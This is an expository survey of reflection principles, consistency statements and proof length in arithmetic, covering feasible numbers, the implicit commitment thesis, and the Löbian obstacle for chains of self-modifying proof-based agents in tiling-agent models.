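The sentence ¬Con(T) ∨ σ is true if at least one of two searches succeeds. A program can alternate between the searches, so the sentence is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence. Since T proves it and is Σ1-sound, it is true. ¬Con(T) is false, so σ is true. One can therefore add Con(T), then the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on, without reaching a contradiction at any finite stage.

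This argument uses only the fact that Con(T) is a true Π1 sentence. Local reflection over T follows from T and true Π1 sentences, as it does over PA, so it is also safe over every Σ1-sound theory.

Adding uniform reflection to a Σ1-sound theory can make it inconsistent. Let T be PA with the false axiom "for some x, F_ε0(x) has no value". PA proves that every instance of "F_ε0(x) has a value" is provable in PA, and hence in T. Uniform reflection for T then gives "F_ε0(x) has a value for every x", which contradicts the axiom. Yet T is Σ1-sound. If it proved a false Σ1 sentence σ, then PA with the true Π1 sentence ¬σ would prove F_ε0 total, but adding true Π1 sentences to PA never makes more functions provably total.

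If T is sound, every uniform reflection axiom for T is true, because whatever T proves is true. The extended theory is then also sound, and one can repeat the step.

| What holds of T | After adding Con(T) | After adding local reflection | After adding uniform reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | possibly inconsistent | possibly inconsistent | possibly inconsistent |
| Σ1-sound | Σ1-sound | Σ1-sound | possibly inconsistent |
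| Sound | sound | sound | sound |

None of this establishes that a given T is sound. T cannot prove even its own Σ1-soundness, since Con(T) would follow. A few mathematicians have doubted even that PA is consistent. Chow, in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, recalls a 2010 lecture where the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky took seriously the possibility that PA is inconsistent. About a year later Edward Nelson announced a proof of its inconsistency, but Terence Tao found an error and Nelson withdrew the claim within days.

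### Proof length gives no warning

Suppose a system S that contains basic arithmetic proves 0 = 1 in m symbols. It then proves every sentence φ in at most about

m + c|φ|

symbols, for some constant c, because 0 = 1 implies φ by a short argument. Judged only by how much it shortens proofs, an axiom that makes a theory inconsistent would be the best possible addition. Savings therefore cannot reveal a fatal axiom, just as they cannot distinguish a true axiom from a false but consistent one.

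Searching for contradictions can give limited evidence that S is consistent. Checking every proof in S of at most n symbols and finding no contradiction establishes Con_S(n), but the shortest contradiction might have n + 1 symbols.

### Four proposals that failed

Alonzo Church wanted to base logic on functions, with each function applicable to any function, including itself. Bertrand Russell had avoided the paradoxes of self-application by sorting objects into types. In *A Set of Postulates for the Foundation of Logic*, Church (1932) hoped to avoid them without types by allowing some expressions to be undefined. In 1935 two of his students, Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser, published a proof that every formula of the system is a theorem. They adapted Richard's paradox, in which a finite phrase defines a number that differs from every number definable by a finite phrase.

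Curry's paradox gives a much shorter contradiction in systems of this kind, if they have the usual rules for "if". For any sentence B, self-application produces a sentence C equivalent to "if C, then B". If we assume C, then "if C, then B" also holds, and B follows. This proves "if C, then B" without any assumption, so C is a theorem, and therefore B is too.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi*, Church isolated the part of his system that dealt only with functions in 1935 and proved it consistent. A revised version became the lambda calculus, now a standard model of computation.

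W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940) added classes to his earlier set theory, New Foundations, much as Gödel–Bernays adds them to Zermelo–Fraenkel. Quine wanted induction for every formula, which New Foundations does not provide. In 1942 Rosser derived the Burali-Forti paradox in the new system. Ordinals measure the lengths of well-ordered collections, so if all ordinals form a set, that set has an ordinal, which must be larger than every ordinal, including itself. The axiom stating which classes are sets caused the contradiction because it allowed definitions that quantify over all classes. In 1950 Hao Wang restricted these definitions to quantifiers over sets and showed that the corrected system is consistent if New Foundations is.

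Per Martin-Löf's type theory of 1971 treated each proposition as a type whose objects are its proofs. To make statements about all propositions, he included a type of all types, which was therefore an object of itself. By 1972 Jean-Yves Girard had derived a form of the Burali-Forti paradox in the theory, so every proposition was provable in it. Martin-Löf later used a series of universes instead, each one an object of the next.

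Many large cardinal axioms assert that there is an elementary embedding of the universe of sets into some part of it. This is a map, other than the identity, such that any formula true of some sets is true of their images in that part. The axioms become stronger as the part comes closer to the whole universe. In 1967, William Reinhardt proposed the extreme case, in which the part is the whole universe.

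In 1971 Kenneth Kunen published a proof that this contradicts Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Let κ be the smallest ordinal that j moves, and let λ be the limit of κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Then j(λ) = λ. A theorem of Paul Erdős and András Hajnal, which uses choice, gives a function f that assigns an ordinal below λ to each countably infinite subset of λ. For every subset A of λ with the same size as λ, f takes every value below λ on the countably infinite subsets of A. Since j preserves truth and j(λ) = λ, j(f) has this property too.

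The ordinals j(α) with α below λ form a subset of λ of full size. So j(f) takes the value κ on some countable set of these ordinals. That set is j(t) for some countable set t, and therefore

κ = j(f)(j(t)) = j(f(t)).

But j sends no ordinal to κ, because it fixes every ordinal below κ and sends κ and everything above it to ordinals larger than κ. Nobody has found a contradiction between Reinhardt's axiom and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory without choice.

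In all four cases, a contradiction was found within about four years. This is not good evidence that inconsistencies are usually found quickly, because a system whose shortest contradiction had 10³⁰ symbols would still seem consistent.

These proposals also differ from adding reflection to a theory one already trusts. Reinhardt's axiom asserts that a new kind of map exists, and set theory can be entirely correct even if there is no such map. But if adding uniform reflection to T leads to a contradiction, T must already prove something false. Someone who believes that everything T proves is true therefore takes no further risk by adding uniform reflection, though someone who believes only that T is consistent does. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* defends the view that believing a theory implicitly commits one to its consistency. Believing set theory does not similarly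 commit one to the existence of Reinhardt's map.

This protection applies only to reflection for the old theory, because a theory with reflection axioms for itself is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

### Parikh's feasible numbers

In some inconsistent theories, every proof of a contradiction is unmanageably long. Parikh described one in 1971 about feasible numbers, which are roughly the numbers someone could actually count up to. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (Carbone, 1999) connects the idea with the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Similarly, adding 1 to a feasible number always seems to give a feasible number, even though nobody could count to 67^(257^729).

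Parikh added to PA a predicate F, for "is feasible", and the following axioms:

- 0 is feasible.
- If x and y are feasible, then so are x + 1, x + y, x × y and every number less than x.
- θ is not feasible.

Here θ is a fixed expression for some gigantic number, and F(x) means that x is feasible. The theory is inconsistent because one can prove that 0, 1, 2 and so on are feasible until one reaches θ, which contradicts the axiom that θ is not feasible. As Buss explains, one can expect every proof of a contradiction to be extremely long because F may not appear in the induction axioms. With induction for F, a few lines would prove every number feasible.

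Parikh proved that if a proof is short enough relative to θ, and its conclusion does not contain F, then PA also proves the conclusion.

A simple case shows why such conclusions are true. Suppose that a proof uses the axioms about sums, products and adding 1 only m times, each time for particular numbers. Consider the m + 1 numbers

2, 4, 16, 256, …, 2^(2^m),

each the square of the one before. Choose one of them, c, and read "x is feasible" as "x is at most c". The instance "if x and y are feasible, then so is x × y" is false on this reading only if x and y are at most c while x × y is greater than c. This can happen for at most one c on the list, since x × y is no greater than the square of the larger factor. The same is true of sums and of adding 1. So m instances rule out at most m of the m + 1 choices, and for some c all the instances are true. If θ is greater than 2^(2^m), then it is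 also true that θ is not feasible. Every axiom used in the proof is now true, so its conclusion is true.

Other proofs first establish general statements about F, such as "for every x, if x is feasible, then so is x¹⁶", and then reuse them. Parikh eliminated these statements with a method due to David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, but this multiplies the number of instances. Suppose that a proof uses the special axioms n times. Suppose also that it uses k logical axioms of the form A(t) → ∃x A(x) in which A mentions F, and that these formulas have at most r quantifiers. If the feasible numbers are closed only under adding 1, Parikh's theorem applies when

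θ > n × E,

where E is a stack of r twos with k(k + 1)/2 on top. Closure under addition and multiplication adds further exponentials at the bottom of the stack, which makes little difference when r is large.

Sazonov (1995), in *On Feasible Numbers*, works out the case in which θ is a stack of 2^1000 twos. Every contradiction then has at least about 2^1000 symbols, or 10^301. (Carbone's printed definition of the notation in Parikh's bound puts the height of the stack first, but only the opposite order agrees with Sazonov's figures.)

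The theory needs such a large θ because fairly short proofs can show that much smaller stacks are feasible. Sazonov argues that such a proof already exists for a stack of 1,000 twos, so even the plausible axiom that 2^1000 is not feasible is unsafe to add. He proposes changing the logic instead, by banning the cut rule so that proofs cannot use general lemmas to stay short.

### How short proofs reach large numbers

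Carbone shows that Parikh's bound is essentially the best possible, using a version of Solovay's method for shortening initial segments. Let F₀ be F, and let F_{i+1}(x) mean

for every z, if F_i(z), then F_i(z^x).

Each F_i holds of 2, because F is closed under multiplication and the rule (z^x)^y = z^(xy) shows that F₁, F₂ and so on are too. As in Gödel–Bernays set theory, each statement then leads to the next:

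F₃(2),  F₂(4),  F₁(16),  F(65,536).

Each additional predicate adds another 2 to the stack of exponents. With n levels of quantifiers, the proof needs a number of lines proportional to n if every formula of the form A → A counts as an axiom, and at most proportional to 2ⁿ otherwise. So no fixed number of nested exponentials could replace the stack in Parikh's bound.

Nor can one bound the feasible numbers by counting only the uses of the special axioms. In another of Carbone's examples, a proof of at most 10n + 7 lines shows that

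2^(2^(2^n))

is feasible, although it uses closure under multiplication only once and closure under adding 1 only twice. When n is 10, at most 107 lines are enough for 2^(2^1024). The proof establishes that x² is feasible whenever x is, applies this statement to its own result to get x⁴, and then does the same with the statement about x⁴ to get x¹⁶.

Carbone represents this reuse with a graph that Buss had introduced, in which arrows connect related occurrences of a formula in a proof. A cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. For some constant c > 0, any proof that m is feasible in at most

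c × log log m

lines must contain a cycle. Without cycles, a proof of N lines can be turned into an explicit expression, built from 0, adding 1, addition and multiplication, for a number at least as large as m. The length of this expression is at most exponential in N, but it must have at least about log m symbols. Removing the cycles from a proof can therefore make it longer by a non-elementary amount.

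In 1985 Albert Dragalin proved a version of Parikh's theorem by cut elimination. His bound depends on the total number of lines N, including those that do not contain F, and contains an exponential tower of 39N fours. Carbone leaves open whether this bound is the best possible.

Replacing "θ is not feasible" with "some number is not feasible" makes the theory consistent. The resulting theory has models that contain infinitely large numbers as well as the ordinary ones, and F is true only of the ordinary ones. In *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, Dean (2018) uses similar models of weaker theories to explain vague words without changing the rules of logic.

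Keeping θ gives some arithmetical truths short proofs that contain almost no information about why they are true. Carbone's example proves that θ is at least 2^(2^(2^n)). The number 2^(2^(2^n)) is feasible, by the proof just described, so if θ were smaller, it would be feasible too, which contradicts the last axiom. The argument takes a number of lines proportional to n and does not involve analyzing the expression θ. Parikh's theorem guarantees that PA also proves the conclusion when θ is large enough, but the PA proof his method yields may be enormous. If θ is smaller than 2^(2^(2^n)), the same lines prove a false statement.

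## Whether accepting a theory justifies adding its reflection axioms

According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts T's axioms is already committed to Con(T) and to reflection for T, although T proves neither. Walter Dean named the thesis in a 2014 paper that criticises it, but the idea is older. Feferman's *Reflecting on incompleteness* (1991) described how reflection principles generate larger and larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory".

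A commitment can also be a reason to give up the theory that leads to it. By the thesis, anyone who accepts PA + ¬Con(PA) is committed to a contradiction, and the sensible response is to drop the theory. So the reflection axioms can at most inherit through the thesis whatever support T already has.

### The argument from truth

The usual argument for the thesis has four steps.

1. Every axiom of T is true.
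2. The rules of logic lead only from truths to truths.
3. By induction on the number of lines in a proof, every theorem of T is true.
4. If the sentence φ is true, then φ.

The weak point is step 3, which uses induction that CT⁻ lacks. The argument needs a reason why someone who accepts induction for the formulas of PA should also accept it for formulas containing "true".

Feferman's notion of reflective closure supplies one. It starts from a version of PA with a single induction axiom about an unspecified predicate P,

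P(0) ∧ ∀n (P(n) → P(n + 1)) → ∀n P(n),

and a rule for substituting any formula for P. The closure adds predicates for truth and falsehood, which may apply to sentences that contain them, and lets one substitute formulas with these predicates too. The thought behind this is that people accept induction because of what the numbers are, so new vocabulary should make no difference.

The stronger form of the closure also has the axiom that P(n) is true if and only if P(n). Weaver, in *Predicativity beyond Γ₀*, objects that substituting a formula for P changes the right-hand side of this axiom but not the code of "P(n)" on the left. Feferman had called this substitution the weakest point in his case. Brauer objects more generally that if reflection follows from T together with a theory of truth, then the commitment to reflection is explicit in accepting both, and the theory of truth is what needs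 defending.

### The argument from certainty

Brauer's own argument uses certainty in place of truth. A person is mathematically certain of a sentence if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist do not count. Let T have finitely many axioms, and let A be their conjunction. The argument has two premises:

- It is certain that if A holds and φ is provable from A, then φ.
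- If ψ and "if ψ, then θ" are both certain, so is θ.

If A is certain, it follows that "if T proves φ, then φ" is certain as well.

Since T proves A, Löb's theorem implies that T proves the conditional in the first premise only when T proves φ. A sceptic about reflection can therefore reject that premise without contradicting T. But the premise only requires that pure logic never leads from a truth to a falsehood, which seems hard to doubt on mathematical grounds. PA even proves every such instance of reflection for pure logic. The argument is less clean when there are infinitely many axioms, because "all the axioms hold" then generalises over sentences, and it is not obvious that one can state it without a notion of truth.

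The conclusion covers only local reflection and only theories that are certain, as Brauer thinks Robinson arithmetic is. A referee showed Brauer a problem with extending it to theories that are justified but not certain. If justification always passed from axioms to everything provable from them, nobody could ever have justifiably believed an inconsistent theory, because they would also have had justification for 0 = 1. That is a very demanding notion of justification. Quine presumably had some reason to believe the axioms of *Mathematical Logic* before Rosser found the contradiction.

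### Standpoints that stop at the theory

Dean argues that some coherent views of arithmetic justify a theory and nothing stronger. One is finitism, as William Tait analysed it in 1981. Tait's finitist can construct every primitive recursive function and accept each theorem of primitive recursive arithmetic. But the finitist has no general concept of a function, so cannot formulate the claim that definition by primitive recursion always works, and cannot accept the theory as a whole.

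Brauer replies that the thesis applies only to someone who accepts T under a fixed description of its axioms. The finitist accepts each axiom but recognises no description that covers them all. The thesis already included this condition because nobody can survey infinitely many axioms one by one, so anyone who believes PA must believe it under some finite description.

Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains all the truths one can perceive directly from a grasp of the natural numbers. Seeing that Con(PA) is true also requires the concept of a proof in PA. Brauer concedes that an animal that could reason with the axioms of PA but had no general concept of proof would have no commitment to reflection. The thesis therefore holds only for creatures that have this concept.

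These replies weaken the thesis little in practice, because anyone considering whether to add Con(T) already has a description of T and knows what a proof is. They do not answer a further objection from Dean. Over PA, uniform reflection is equivalent to transfinite induction up to ε0, and it may seem implausible that accepting ordinary induction commits anyone to that. Brauer finds this commitment plausible enough and regards the disagreement as a clash of intuitions.

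### From every instance to the generalisation

Łełyk and Nicolai derive uniform reflection from two conditions that look much weaker. I(T) denotes the set of sentences that accepting T commits a person to.

- Invariance: suppose a polynomial-time program turns each proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in T′, and a very weak theory of arithmetic proves that it does. Then I(T) is included in I(T′).
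- Reflection: suppose that the weak theory proves that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of T. Then ∀x A(x) is in I(T).

Each condition is harmless on its own. The first, invariance, holds if accepting T commits a person to nothing beyond T. The second requires generalisations, but these add no theorems to a theory like PA, whose axioms come from schemes.

To combine the two conditions, let T′ be T plus the axiom "if p is a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n)" for each particular p and n. T already proves each of these axioms, and a program can find the proofs in polynomial time. By the second condition, I(T′) contains the generalisation over all p and n, which is uniform reflection for φ. By invariance, I(T) contains it too. Conversely, the consequences of T plus uniform reflection satisfy both conditions, so the two conditions alone cannot yield anything stronger.

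A sceptic can answer that these sentences are axioms of T′ only because T proves each of them. Together, the two conditions require a person to accept ∀x A(x) as soon as the weak theory proves that T proves every A(n), which is already a form of reflection, though a rather compelling one.

Weaver's puzzle concerns the same inference. Suppose we can show that a rational agent would accept every sentence in some set S. The agent should be able to see this too, and should then accept that S is consistent. But if S is a theory, it does not prove its own consistency, so S does not contain everything the agent would accept.

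Weaver's target was the received account of predicativism, the view that one may define a set only in terms of sets already built. Feferman and Kurt Schütte had independently concluded that predicative reasoning can establish each ordinal below a certain ordinal Γ₀, but not Γ₀ itself. In one version of this account, the reasoner adds uniform reflection to a base theory and repeats the step up to an ordinal a, once there is a proof that a is an ordinal. Call the resulting theory S_a. The reasoner may then make every inference of the form

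a is an ordinal, and S_a proves φ; therefore φ.

But the reasoner may not accept the general statement that, for every a, if a is an ordinal and S_a proves φ, then φ. Accepting it would lead past Γ₀. Weaver asks what could make someone accept all the inferences but reject the general statement.

It is consistent to accept the rule without the axiom, since the reflection rule is likewise weaker than the reflection axioms. But doing so needs a reason that does not equally support the axiom, and that reason is missing. Georg Kreisel suggested that the general statement involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that each single inference involves that concept just as much. On Weaver's reading, Kreisel also argued that the later proofs use sets that are not available until the earlier proofs are complete. But then the reasoner could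 not reach even the first infinite stage of the construction, which requires seeing that all the finite stages exist without building them one at a time.

Weaver lists some ways to avoid this conclusion. The agent may be unable to recognise S as a legitimate set, as with Tait's finitist. The language may be unable to express the consistency of S. Or the agent may see that each sentence has an acceptable proof and still be unable to accept all the sentences, though Weaver finds it hard to imagine beliefs that would have this effect.

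A machine that reasons within one formal theory T, and may act only after proving ∀n A(n), can prove that T proves every instance A(n) and still not be allowed to act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013) explains this problem with examples mostly adapted from work on self-modifying AI. T proves that all its finite consistency statements are provable in T, so if it could always pass from "T proves every A(n)" to "every A(n)", it would prove Con(T), which a consistent T cannot do.

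The puzzle is best read as an argument that no list of axioms can be both complete and recognisable as complete by the person it describes. Brauer draws this conclusion about mathematical certainty. Suppose a person were certain that some computable list of axioms proved all and only the sentences that are mathematically certain. Then the list's consistency would also be certain, but the list does not prove it. A person can still be certain that everything on a list is correct, as long as they leave open that the list may be incomplete.

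### Weaker commitments

Cezary Cieśliński proposes that accepting T makes reflection believable, a view that *Reflecting on believability* (2024) compares with its rivals. He extends T with a predicate for "is believable". All theorems of T are believable, and so is whatever follows from believable sentences by modus ponens. If every A(n) is believable, then so is ∀x A(x). The extended theory proves that the reflection axioms for T are believable, but does not prove the axioms themselves. One then needs a separate reason to move from "φ is believable" to φ, and may decline to do so if there is evidence against φ.

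Weaver's 2013 paper uses a similar predicate, "is assertible". Its theory includes the principle that if A, then A is assertible, but no general principle for inferring A from "A is assertible". The theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that the statement of its own consistency is assertible. This does not contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the theory does not prove the consistency statement. If the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. If the underlying theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), however, the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

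For someone who is satisfied with a proof that a statement is assertible, such a predicate gives much of the reduction in proof length that a consistency axiom would. The theory can prove in about log n symbols that its finite consistency statement for n is assertible, though the statement itself still needs a long proof.

In a 2019 paper that Brauer discusses, Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza hold that the unavoidable commitment in accepting a theory is to a theory of truth that adds no theorems about numbers. How much that theory of truth would shorten proofs depends on its axioms, as with CT⁻ and its extension.

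### Three grounds for the axiom

One possible reason to add Con(T) is that a stronger theory S proves it. If S is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, then Con(T) is true, because S would refute it if it were false. For uniform reflection, S must also be sound for the sentences concerned. In either case the proof transfers confidence from S to T, but when S includes T, anyone who doubts T has at least as much reason to doubt S. Brauer gives the example of Zermelo's original set theory, which Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory proves consistent using replacement. Someone who is not certain of replacement does not gain certainty from that proof.

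Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, points out that whether such a proof can add any support depends on a general dispute about justification. Conservatives hold that an argument can justify its conclusion only if one already has justification for what the argument presupposes. On this view a soundness proof can't justify its conclusion, since it presupposes that the axioms are true. Liberals drop this requirement, so they can accept the proof as a justification. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, finds several arguments for the implicit commitment thesis inadequate, and suggests that soundness proofs explain why reflection principles are true instead of justifying them. That seems right for PA, since few people doubted its reflection principles before they saw a proof. Once someone accepts S, reflection for T is already a theorem of S,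 and the open question is whether to add Con(S).

Another argument for adding these axioms is inductive. Mathematicians have used PA for more than a century without finding a contradiction. This is good evidence for Con(PA), and even better evidence for Con_PA(n) when n is about the length of the proofs people write. But it is weak evidence for reflection. If PA is consistent, PA + ¬Con(PA) would never produce a contradiction either, although it is not Σ1-sound. Parikh's theory of feasible numbers is inconsistent, but its contradictions are too long to find, so it would have the same record. Evidence for Σ1-soundness would have to come from cases where the theory proved that a search succeeds and the search then did succeed, and many such searches take too long to run.

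The third ground is entitlement. Theories of entitlement allow for warranted beliefs that do not rest on any further beliefs (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Entitlement*). *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (Graham and Pedersen 2020) traces the distinction between entitlement and justification to Tyler Burge and Crispin Wright. On this view, mathematical inquiry in T presupposes that T is consistent, so anyone working in T may believe Con(T) by default. *On Reflection* (Horsten 2021) argues that reflecting on a theory one accepts can in this way produce warranted belief in new principles without justifying them.

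Entitlement covers theories that are far from certain, to which Brauer's argument does not apply, but it provides weaker support. It lapses when evidence against the theory appears, and until then it does not distinguish good theories from bad ones. Church would have been as entitled to accept the consistency of his 1932 postulates, which turned out to be inconsistent, as anyone is to accept that of PA. It is also less clear that inquiry presupposes uniform reflection than that it presupposes consistency, since a person can investigate a theory's consequences while suspecting that some are false.

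### Shorter proofs as a reason

Gödel thought that shorter proofs could count in favour of an axiom. In a 1947 essay on Cantor's continuum problem, he suggested judging new axioms partly by their "verifiable" consequences, meaning theorems that can be proved without the axiom but have much simpler proofs with it.

When an axiom φ is added to T, this test can show only that T + φ is inconsistent. T + φ proves everything that T proves, so if it is consistent, it cannot give the wrong answer on a sentence that T settles. PA does not decide Con(PA), so Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) both pass the test when added to PA. A preference between them therefore needs some other justification.

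Usefulness can still be a reason to rely on an axiom, rather than a reason to believe it. Brauer notes that accepting a theory includes deciding to reason with it, which would be pointless if the theory proved everything. But a theory can work well in practice if its only proofs of contradictions are too long to write. Someone who will never write a proof of more than 10¹² symbols can avoid contradictions as long as Con_T(10¹²) is true, whether or not Con(T) is.

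## Chains of agents that trust weaker theories, and their cost in proof length

A machine that acts only on proofs has to decide which theory's proofs to accept when it builds another machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, an early draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. A design "tiles" if agents that follow it will build more agents of the same kind. In the most direct version, each new agent has to reason in a weaker theory than its parent, so it loses some of the parent's short proofs.

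### Why the child's theory must be weaker

An agent in this model has a goal G and a theory S. It performs an act b only after finding a proof in S that b leads to G. One possible act is to build a child agent with the same goal and a theory S′.

The parent usually cannot predict what the child will do, since a useful child will think of acts that the parent has not considered. But the parent does know that the child will perform b only if S′ proves that b leads to G. To conclude that building the child leads to G, the parent therefore needs a proof in S of

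for every act b, if S′ proves "b leads to G", then b leads to G.

This is uniform reflection for S′, restricted to one formula. If S proves it, we can say that S trusts S′.

S cannot usefully trust itself. By Löb's theorem, S proves "if S proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G" only when it already proves that b leads to G. If S trusted itself, and so proved this statement for every act b, it would also prove that every act leads to G, including acts that prevent G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

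S also cannot trust a theory that includes S. Suppose S proves that a particular bad act does not lead to G. If S trusts S′, then S proves that S′ has no proof that the act leads to G, and therefore that S′ is consistent. If S′ included S, then S would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if S is consistent.

Adding an axiom that the theory itself is true does not help. Alexander (2020) shows in *Self-referential theories* that, given some other mild axioms, a theory is untrue if its axioms state both that it is true and which program lists its theorems. He also constructs families of true theories that only just avoid this combination.

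### The hierarchy T+1, T+2, …, T+ω

Repeatedly adding reflection axioms gives a sequence of theories for successive generations of agents. Let T+0 be T, and let T+(k + 1) be T+k together with the uniform reflection axioms for T+k. If T is sound, then every T+k is sound, because adding uniform reflection axioms to a sound theory preserves soundness.

An agent in T+k can build a child in T+(k − 1), which can build one in T+(k − 2), and so on. After k generations, the descendant reasons in T and trusts no theory in the hierarchy. An agent in T+5 can therefore have at most five generations of descendants.

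T+ω contains all the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. An agent in T+ω can pick any number m and build a child in T+m. It could pick 2^1000, which allows about 10^301 generations, but it has to choose a specific number. T+ω proves of each T+m that it is trustworthy, but does not prove the general statement that they all are. Weaver's puzzle has the same gap between instances and generalisation. A proof in T+ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some T+m. Trusting every T+m at once would therefore amount to trusting T+ω.

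The hierarchy can continue past ω. An agent in T+(ω + 1) can build a child in T+ω and let it choose m, and agents at higher levels can postpone the choice further. But each child's level is a smaller ordinal than its parent's, and no sequence of ordinals descends forever. Every chain of descendants therefore ends, even when its length can't be predicted.

### What each generation loses

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were concerned with trust rather than proof length, but one can derive the costs from the bounds on finite consistency statements.

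A parent agent in T+k has reflection axioms for T+(k − 1), so it can prove Con(T+(k − 1)). By substituting a number m, it can prove that T+(k − 1) has no proof of a contradiction with at most m symbols. For a fixed k, this takes about log m symbols. The parent's child agent reasons in T+(k − 1) without these axioms, so it needs at least m^ε symbols, for some ε > 0, to prove the same statement. When m is 2^1000, the parent's proof fits on a few pages, while the child's has at least about 10^295 symbols, by Pudlak's 1987 bound.

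The child keeps the axioms for the levels below its own. The table compares the two agents for k ≥ 2, ignoring constants.

| Theory whose consistency up to m symbols is to be proved | Length of the parent's proof in T+k | Length of the child's proof in T+(k − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| T+(k − 2) | log m | log m |
| T+(k − 1) | log m | at least m^ε, at most polynomial in m |
| T+k | at least m^ε, at most polynomial in m | at least m^ε, no polynomial upper bound known |

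The last entry depends on Pudlák's conjecture that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of T + Con(T). T+k includes T+(k − 1) and its consistency, so if the conjecture holds for T+(k − 1), the child has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of T+k.

The loss extends beyond these statements. T+(k − 1) does not prove its own consistency, so by the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, no computable function bounds how much longer the child's proofs can be than the parent's for theorems that both can prove. The child also cannot prove some of the parent's theorems, including that certain programs halt on every input.

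### Many reflection steps or one

Reflection can also be expensive if an agent applies it one level at a time. Suppose an agent in T+n has established that

T+(n − 1) proves that T+(n − 2) proves that … T proves φ.

A proof in T+n can remove the outermost "proves that" with a reflection axiom for T+(n − 1), the next with one for T+(n − 2), and so on. This takes at least n lines. If each layer quotes the next by its code, each layer also multiplies the statement's length by a constant factor, so the length is exponential in n. A formula that describes the layers by their number avoids this growth, and the whole proof then has about n log n symbols for a fixed φ.

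A quantified argument is much shorter. Let N_j be the statement with j layers, so that N_0 is φ and N_{j+1} is "T+j proves N_j". T proves, by induction on j,

for every j, T+j proves "if N_j, then φ".

The induction works because T+(j + 1) can use reflection for T+j to get from N_{j+1} to N_j, and can then use the proof for j. Taking j = n − 1, the agent learns that T+(n − 1) proves "if N_{n−1}, then φ". It already knows that T+(n − 1) proves N_{n−1}, so it concludes that T+(n − 1) proves φ, and one reflection axiom then gives φ.

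This proof has about log n symbols. For n = 2^1000, a few thousand symbols replace more than 10^301 lines. As with the reflection rule, the agent shortens the proof by proving that a long derivation exists without writing it out.

T+(ω + 1) has reflection for T+ω, so it can show with one proof of fixed length that N_n implies φ for every n. T+ω cannot prove this generalisation, because the case φ = "0 = 1" would imply the consistency of T+ω. For any particular n, though, moving up to T+(ω + 1) shortens the proof only by the length of the numeral for n. The large saving comes from quantifying over the levels, which T+n can already do.

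### A chain with no first level

If the levels descended forever, there would be no last generation. For n = 0, 1, 2, ..., let the theory D_n be PA plus uniform reflection for D_{n+1}. This definition is circular, because each theory refers to the next. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

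However, all of these theories are inconsistent. Let L be the sentence "every D_n is inconsistent". D_n can argue that if L holds, then D_{n+1} proves 0 = 1, so by reflection 0 = 1. Every D_n therefore refutes L, and PA can verify this for all n at once. If PA proved L, every D_n would prove L too and would be inconsistent, which is what L states. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves

Prov_PA(⌜L⌝) → L.

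PA proves L by Löb's theorem, and PA is sound, so L is true. The argument uses only the consistency of D_{n+1}, so the chain would collapse even if each theory had just a consistency axiom for the next.

### Herreshoff's guard

Herreshoff's version adds a condition to each reflection axiom. H_n is PA plus all axioms of the form

if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then A,

where A is a reflection axiom for H_{n+1} and ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. For any particular n, PA can check the condition by decoding n and inspecting the result. H_n then has reflection for H_{n+1}, and the chain never runs out.

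The string that n codes has about log n symbols, so the check takes a number of symbols polynomial in log n. Even at generation 2^1000, this is only a polynomial in 1,000. If the condition instead ruled out contradictions with any code up to n, it would be a finite consistency statement for ZF, and PA has no known proofs of such statements with length polynomial in log n.

The child still needs longer proofs than its parent for some statements. After the check, H_n can prove in about log m further symbols that H_{n+1} has no proof of a contradiction with at most m symbols, whereas H_{n+1} needs at least m^ε symbols to prove the same statement.

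The chain is consistent if ZF is. Suppose within ZF that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. The axioms of H_n beyond PA are then vacuous, so H_n has the same theorems as PA. H_{n−1} is equivalent to PA with reflection added once, H_{n−2} to PA with reflection added twice, and so on up to H_0. ZF proves that all of these theories are consistent. ZF therefore proves that if H_0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If H_0 really were inconsistent, ZF could verify that and would prove its own consistency, so ZF would be inconsistent. The consistency of the other theories follows from that of H_0, because H_n proves that H_{n+1} is consistent, so if H_{n+1} were inconsistent, H_n would be too.

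Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in this chain are nevertheless unsound. Every H_n proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let θ_n be "ZF has a contradiction with code n or higher", and let L now be "for every n, H_n proves θ_n". H_n proves that L implies θ_n, as follows. By L, H_{n+1} proves θ_{n+1}. Either n codes a contradiction, or H_n has reflection for H_{n+1} and θ_{n+1} is true. In both cases θ_n is true. As in the proof for the plain chain, PA then proves L by Löb's theorem, so every H_n proves θ_n.

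This false theorem could mislead an agent. Suppose the agent wants a button to be pressed eventually, and it can build a machine that waits for a contradiction in ZF and then presses it. H_n proves that the machine will press the button, but if ZF is consistent, the machine waits forever.

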